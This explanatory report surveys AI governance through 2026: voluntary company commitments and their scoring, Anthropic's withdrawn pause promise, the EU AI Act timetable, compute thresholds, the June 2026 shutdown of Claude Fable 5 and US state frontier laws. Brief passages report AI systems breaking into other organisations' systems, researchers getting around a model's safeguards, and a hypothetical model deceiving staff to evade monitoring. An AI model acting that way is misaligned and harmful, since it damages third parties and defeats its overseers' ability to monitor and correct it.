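The best-known promises date from July 2023, when the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned parameters that would let a thief run the model. They said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

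Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

### From a pledge to a score

The White House document was three pages long and gave no test for whether a company had done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore divided its text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the commitments. The commitment on model weights became three questions:

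1. Does the company keep and use the weights in a secure environment?
2. Does it have a programme for detecting insider threats?
3. Does it limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it?

Anthropic earned the first and second points, while OpenAI and Microsoft earned the first and third, so all three scored 67 percent on this commitment. Amazon and Google earned one point each.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. That level of agreement is only moderately good, because two people guessing at yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to vague wording in the pledges, such as "protecting children". Meta got the point for protecting children because it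 worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The average scores varied a lot between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
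| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues report Palantir's score inconsistently. Their abstract reports 17 percent, which is the average if Palantir scored zero. Their detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent. The overall average rounds to 53 percent either way.

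The 92 percent score for marking AI content is too high, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received full points by default. Without those 32 points, the share of available points that companies earned would fall from 53 to 50 percent.

### What the scores can and cannot show

A zero means the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment, which is different from finding a breach. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights very well, say nothing about it for good security reasons, and score zero.

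Secrecy is a weaker excuse for low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because companies must publicize a reward for it to attract many reports. Eight companies scored zero on this measure. Even on model weights, each of the three points went to at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

High scores also need caution. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published about themselves, leaving out leaks and press reports, so a company with good documentation scores well. The scores also don't show that the pledges changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent, but the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had good commercial reasons to do so without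 a pledge.

The data end on December 31, 2024, and later events show why the scores should not be treated as safety ratings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the six highest scorers. Between July and September 2026, each of them disclosed that its AI had broken into other organisations' systems, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. These companies also build the most capable models, so they had more opportunity for such accidents than a company like Adobe. Still, OpenAI had the best score, and one of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before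 the hacking began.

Other scorecards also depend on what companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired Wang and colleagues' method, uses 100 indicators to grade what developers reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Because it is presented as a measure of transparency, it avoids treating silence as misconduct, but it does not measure safety itself.

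Scorecards can still be useful. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index that grades technology companies on users' rights. The researcher read internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index had given campaigners clear and newsworthy information.

### Who has published a safety framework

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House pledges. The others included xAI, the French company Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. The main promise in Seoul was to have a safety framework, and it is easier to check whether a company has one than whether it has kept a promise to protect children.

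Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies that had adopted a framework by early 2026. Their count is not limited to the 16 Seoul signatories, so at least four of those 16 still had no framework almost two years after signing.

Chinese developers have made separate promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. Five more joined an updated version of the pledge in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results, so it would get no credit for these tests under Wang and colleagues' method.

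California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking one can now be illegal. An outsider would need a company's internal records to properly check whether it has complied. It also matters which document the law applies to, because Anthropic has written a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this shows Anthropic will submit one document for the law and write a different one "for real".

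A more charitable explanation is that a company will probably promise less if the state can fine it for breaking its promises. Keeping a second document lets the company hold on to its more ambitious promises, though the law doesn't enforce them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

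In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the policy's fourth level by the time it reached the third. It had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, though it lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had first promised. Anthropic's main list of policy changes on its website didn't mention that it had removed the promise, so readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find out.

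The larger change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. It gave three reasons.

Anthropic's first reason was that its tests no longer gave clear results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were out before they finished. Anthropic also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate". It said that the safeguards for the most capable models would be "very hard to meet unilaterally", citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that nobody can currently achieve the strictest standard for protecting model weights. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened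 competition".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Existing protections stayed in the first group, while a standard that would stop state-backed thieves from stealing model weights moved to the second. The company also committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding. It will grade its own progress toward those goals.

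Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that it always had an escape clause. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic nevertheless let people believe the promise was binding, and never corrected them.

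Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting an unacceptable risk would get the same reaction. They also worry that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken theirs without adding anything in return, and that outside review of the new Risk Reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

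Williams and Freund still mildly favoured the change. They argue that a company bound by a promise it can't realistically fulfil has an incentive to deny that its model has crossed the threshold, or to claim that the model adds little to the existing danger. They would rather have an honest report than such a promise. Their defence of the revision is reasonable, but they concede the critics' main point, that the promise would probably not have held when it mattered. They say they never thought a pause likely.

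The episode also shows a problem with scoring companies, because a company that withdraws a promise before it is due never breaks it. Wang and colleagues avoided this by scoring against a fixed text from 2023, but safety frameworks change often. Anthropic, for example, put three more versions of its policy into effect by the end of May 2026.

### A pause without a promise

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive announced that the company had stopped general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on future ones.

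Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay of its next AI model. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

Anthropic does seem to give something up by pausing, though how much is hard to judge from outside because it depends on how nearly ready the next model was. A sceptic could still call the pause good publicity, since it came 11 days after the company's stock market debut. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people had dismissed an earlier essay by Amodei, which called for slower progress, as marketing before the share sale.

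Anthropic's conduct in 2026 suggests that a published promise is a poor guide to what a company will do. It withdrew its promise to pause when keeping it looked too burdensome, and later chose to delay training by six weeks though nothing obliged it to. The old promise might have required a much longer pause, because it had no time limit and better safeguards could have taken years to develop.

Competition probably explains much of that difference. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would halve its lead and a second would eliminate it. A company can therefore pause briefly on its own, but a long pause requires its competitors to stop too, either voluntarily or because a law makes them.

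Amodei draws a similar conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This promise to pause is vaguer than the one the company withdrew in February.

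### The White House accord of September 2026

The latest collective promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 pledges.

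The text is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control, which each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
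3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The signatories are supposed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

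Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 pledges for vague wording, for asking the same of very different companies, and for giving the public no way to check them. The accord deals with these faults only in part:

| Fault in the 2023 pledges | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vague wording | Whether a company has an auditor or a board committee is a factual question. Whether its controls are "robust" is still a matter of opinion. |
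| The same promises for every company | There are fewer signatories, and most are developers of frontier models. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same terms. |
| No public verification | An outsider now examines the controls, but the four layers include no duty to publish the findings. |

Researchers could turn the four layers into yes-or-no indicators much more easily than they could the 2023 pledges. But a company might then score 100 percent even if its auditor was lenient and nobody outside the company read the audit report. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publicly report what they had done about each part of a commitment six months after making it. If the accord had included this requirement, the first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

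The signatories and the government disagree about how much the accord achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

Since then Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who examine a company's safety practices from within. This resembles the accord's third layer, but it can't be credited to the accord because Anthropic had already committed to it in Amodei's earlier essay. OpenAI matched that commitment soon after the essay appeared. Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given the evaluators all the employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

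## How long AI rules have taken and what changed meanwhile

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on April 21, 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and set detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier. Legislators added one late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the gap obvious.

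### The timetable of the EU AI Act

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the act | 0 | GPT-3 is ten months old |
| December 2022 | Member states agree their position | 19 | ChatGPT is six days old |
| June 2023 | Parliament's version adds duties for "foundation models" | 25 | GPT-4 is three months old |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the act, with a chapter on general-purpose models | 31 | Google announces Gemini the same week |
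| August 2024 | The act enters into force | 39 | OpenAI previews o1, its first "reasoning" model, six weeks later |
| February 2025 | Eight bans apply | 45 | The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is two weeks old |
| August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models apply | 51 | GPT-5 follows five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of these models | 63 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is under two months old |
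| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 | |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside products apply | 87 | |

Duties on general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year after that. The high-risk duties will take far longer, even though they were in the plan from the start, so surprise at a new technology can't explain most of the delay.

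The 79 months before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply consist of 39 months to pass the law, 24 months that the law allowed for companies to prepare, and 16 months of postponement. Lawmakers included the preparation time deliberately, and some of it was probably necessary. The postponement has attracted most of the criticism but is only a fifth of the total.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

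Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, moved the dates. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The high-risk duties were due to apply six days later. The EU can therefore pass a law in eight months when its institutions want one and a deadline is close. The original act was much longer, and its negotiators had to settle disputes over matters such as police use of facial recognition.

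Missing standards were a more specific obstacle. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by the end of April 2025. The first was published in July 2026, about 15 months late and just before companies were supposed to rely on it. Without standards, a company can still comply with the act, but it must work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" requires, and it gets no presumption of conformity.

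The Commission first proposed that the duties apply some months after it confirmed that adequate standards or other guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators instead fixed those latest dates. This gives companies certainty, but the duties will not apply sooner if the standards are finished early. The missing standards justified a delay, but not necessarily one this long.

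In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies also called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman publicly ruled one out, but the Commission proposed a postponement four months later. By then European politicians had become more concerned with competitiveness, partly because of a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who argued that regulation was holding back European technology firms.

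Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the omnibus used the language of "simplification" and "burden reduction". Raposo thinks the act overregulates high-risk AI and complains that the EU only gave itself more time without fixing this. Lobbying, the late standards and the politics all pushed in the same direction, so we can't tell from the timetable alone how much each contributed.

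### What the EU did not postpone

The parts of the act that matter most for frontier AI kept their dates. The duties on general-purpose models still apply, including the extra ones for the most powerful models. Most of the transparency rules are still due in August 2026. These rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market got four more months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

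The omnibus also strengthened the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office is now the sole supervisor of certain AI systems built on these models and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. According to National Law Review, it can carry out inspections, demand information and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while an infringement continues. This suggests that industry had not fully captured the process.

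The omnibus even added a ban on AI systems that generate sexualised images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists this as the ninth prohibited practice. The ban took effect in December 2026, about 11 months after a scandal in which people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make such images of real people in the last days of 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. It probably came quickly because the harm was easy to understand and few companies would defend it, more than because of anything about the procedure.

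The Commission has had little time for enforcement. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models is four months old, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How a computing threshold ages

Legislators chose the amount of computing used in training to pick out the general-purpose models that deserve the strictest duties. The EU act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, as did a 2023 American executive order. A developer can estimate the number before training begins, because training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

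| Model | N | D | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |

DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several difficult tests of mathematics and programming. Llama 3.1 could not match o1 on those tests, yet it is above the EU's threshold while V3 is far below it. About 13 months after negotiators agreed on the threshold, some models above it were already less capable than some below it.

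A fixed computing threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. If the computing used for the largest models grows fourfold each year, roughly the pace of recent years, it increases tenfold in 20 months, and developers well behind the leaders start to cross a threshold meant only for the leaders. If better methods also halve the computing needed for a given capability every eight months, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes less than 10^25 after about 27 months. A dangerous model could then fall below thresholds set at either level.

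Computing done after training weakens the thresholds further. A model needs about 2 × N operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer from V3 takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. If a user lets the model reason for 100,000 tokens on each of 100 attempts, it uses 10,000 times as much computing and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. But its training total, and so its legal category, stays the same. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, but not the computing used when people run the model.

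Both laws allow for some revision. The Commission can change the EU's threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027. A threshold based on what models can do, like the classified one under Executive Order 14409, should stay useful for longer, but it requires someone to test the models.

### Small testers and large companies

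The government bodies that do this testing are tiny compared with the companies they examine. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the staff of the American center, then called CAISI, at roughly 30.

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| American center (CAISI, now CAISSI) | About 30 | $10 million a year from Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million a year |
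| EU AI Office | More than 125 | €46.5 million in initial funding |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Many of the EU AI Office's staff promote AI research and adoption rather than supervise anyone. The American center also has part of a $10 million government loan, which brings its funding for the 2026 fiscal year to about $15 million, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of the center's yearly appropriation in less than two hours and the British institute's budget in about 15 hours. In November, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, over three times the center's staff.

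Testing a model costs far less than building one, so an inspector needs less money than the company it inspects. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year, and Rasser cites the think tank's figure of $84 million for a properly equipped one. This is a modest sum for Congress. The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, received $1.85 billion, according to a letter from House members (2026). FedScoop (2026) reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January that the center could use more resources.

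The center also has problems that more money would not solve. The Associated Press reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter asking the White House about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. If the center can't publish, it can do little to help legislators keep rules up to date, however good its tests are.

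### An American order that lasted under 15 months

The United States moved faster than the EU at first. On October 30, 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's launch, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly.

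Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finished the rule. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took almost three times as long to arrive, but no single politician can cancel them. The American order was quick to issue and easy to revoke because it needed only one person's approval.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, left testing voluntary and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, his administration forced two of the world's most capable models out of service.

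Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

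The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model found software vulnerabilities for them and once wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, speaking for the government's side, said this could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code.

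Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it had some outside support. According to CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, security expert Katie Moussouris read the research at Anthropic's request and concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published its evidence, so the danger remains unproven.

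The legal authority was doubtful too. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to China. This one cited a regulation about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

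Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Users receive answers but never the model's weights or code, and the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis "plausible" but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23.

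Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. On June 26, it had already let more than 100 American companies and agencies resume using Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to report malicious use. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

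The episode shows that a government can act on a frontier model within days by stretching an existing law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already let officials impose a licence requirement immediately. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, officials had considered using export controls on Anthropic some weeks earlier, over a South Korean company's access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic revoked that access. Similarly, Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law in March 2023 to make OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, long before any AI statute was ready. Governments can therefore take emergency measures under old laws much faster than they can make new rules.

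The American action was fast partly because it skipped the steps that catch mistakes. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked what evidence and criteria the department had used and whether it had tested other companies' models the same way.

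Rasser sees a risk of capture in a system where one company's private report to a cabinet secretary can take another company's product off the market. Amazon competes with Anthropic, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing, so it too stood to lose from the shutdown. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call. Others suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow some military uses of its models. Because the decision was made in secret, there is no public evidence to confirm or rule out either suspicion.

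Nobody has published a total for the economic damage. Anthropic's lost sales were probably well below $2.3 billion, which is about what all its products would have earned in 18 days at the May rate, because its other models stayed on sale. Customers lost a tool without warning, including people who used it to fix security flaws, and the new filter blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. Foreign governments and companies also learned that the US government could cut off their access overnight. Lawfare reports that a Japanese developer soon advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls.

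The shutdown also changed what "voluntary" means for other developers. After a government request, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

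## Counting and mapping the many rule-makers, from US states to the United Nations

By November 2025, American state legislators had introduced 1,134 AI bills that year and enacted 131 of them. The count comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants federal law to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It covers AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor measure of how much states regulate frontier models. That November, California's SB 53 was the only comprehensive state law on frontier developers. New York enacted one in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026.

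### How far the frontier laws differ

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The comparison below uses the text of SB 53 from AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), and the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate.

| Duty or power | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
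| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers | Same |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the regulator agrees to |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
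| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel at large developers | No provision |
| Register with the state | No | Every two years, with details of ownership and a fee |
| Update the rules | A state department recommends new definitions | The regulator can add reporting duties itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
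| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

A company can obey both laws by following the stricter one on each point. Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that one of its models has deceived staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California. Both states require the same four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can therefore write one report by Thursday and send it to both. Each state may also accept reports under an equivalent federal rule, if one is created.

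The laws are so similar because New York copied California, and the amendments that did so removed two provisions from the legislature's original version. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes both. The first would have required large developers to have an annual audit by an outside body. The second would have extended the act to models that learn by imitating a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation, which can produce a capable model with far less computing. It would have covered some of the models that a computing threshold misses.

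New York also copied a gap in the definition of a critical safety incident, which under both acts includes the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a developer's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident until somebody was hurt, by which time a warning would be much less useful.

Illinois then restored the audit. It is the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden. The audit requirement starts in January 2028. Levi and colleagues think the act adds to "an emerging patchwork" of state laws. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the same three acts "substantially harmonized" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*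 (2026). It thinks they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models everywhere.

The second description fits better, since no duty in one of the three states appears to conflict with a duty in another. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. Few developers could afford to leave all three, so Illinois's audit will probably apply to every large developer in the country, though only one state voted for it. Ostrom hoped that many independent authorities would work this way, with one trying a rule that another had dropped. But Illinois legislators are also making a decision for people in other states, who can't vote them out.

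### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA says overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. The association lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* attributes only $39 billion of the $600 billion to savings on government purchases. The other $561 billion, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue from an expected productivity boom. That revenue estimate depends on the assumptions that state laws would slow AI adoption, that a ten-year pause on them would speed it up, and that faster adoption would make the whole economy more productive.

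Federal taxes take about 17 percent of national output, so $561 billion in extra revenue over the decade would require roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output, or $330 billion a year, which is about 1 percent of the American economy. Some state laws may well be costly, but the estimate holds only if they would reduce output by that much in an average year.

The result is also sensitive to the assumptions. A separate estimate by the same CCIA economist, Wagener, puts the ten-year benefit at up to $269 billion, made up of $65 billion in cheaper purchases and up to $204 billion in tax revenue. The tax figure in the $600 billion estimate is nearly three times as large. Neither total subtracts anything for harm the state laws might have prevented.

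### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The $600 billion figure also describes a much broader policy than the main bill now before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. It went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill starts from the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws and adds duties as a company grows. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

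- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both measured over three years, would also publish a safety framework, register, and undergo an annual compliance audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge continuously whether its safeguards are adequate.

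The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard requires the verifier to do more than check whether a company follows its own policy. The verifier has to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the result.

If a verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so the bill would provide criteria and appeals for emergencies like the shutdown of June 2026, which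 had neither.

The bill is stricter than the state laws in several ways. It would count theft of model weights as an incident even if no injury resulted. It would also allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million. The same conduct could cost $1 million in California if a court treated it as one violation.

The Commerce official could raise the act's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, only Congress could extend the act to dangerous models that need less computing, a limit that looks worse as models change.

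### A floor or a ceiling

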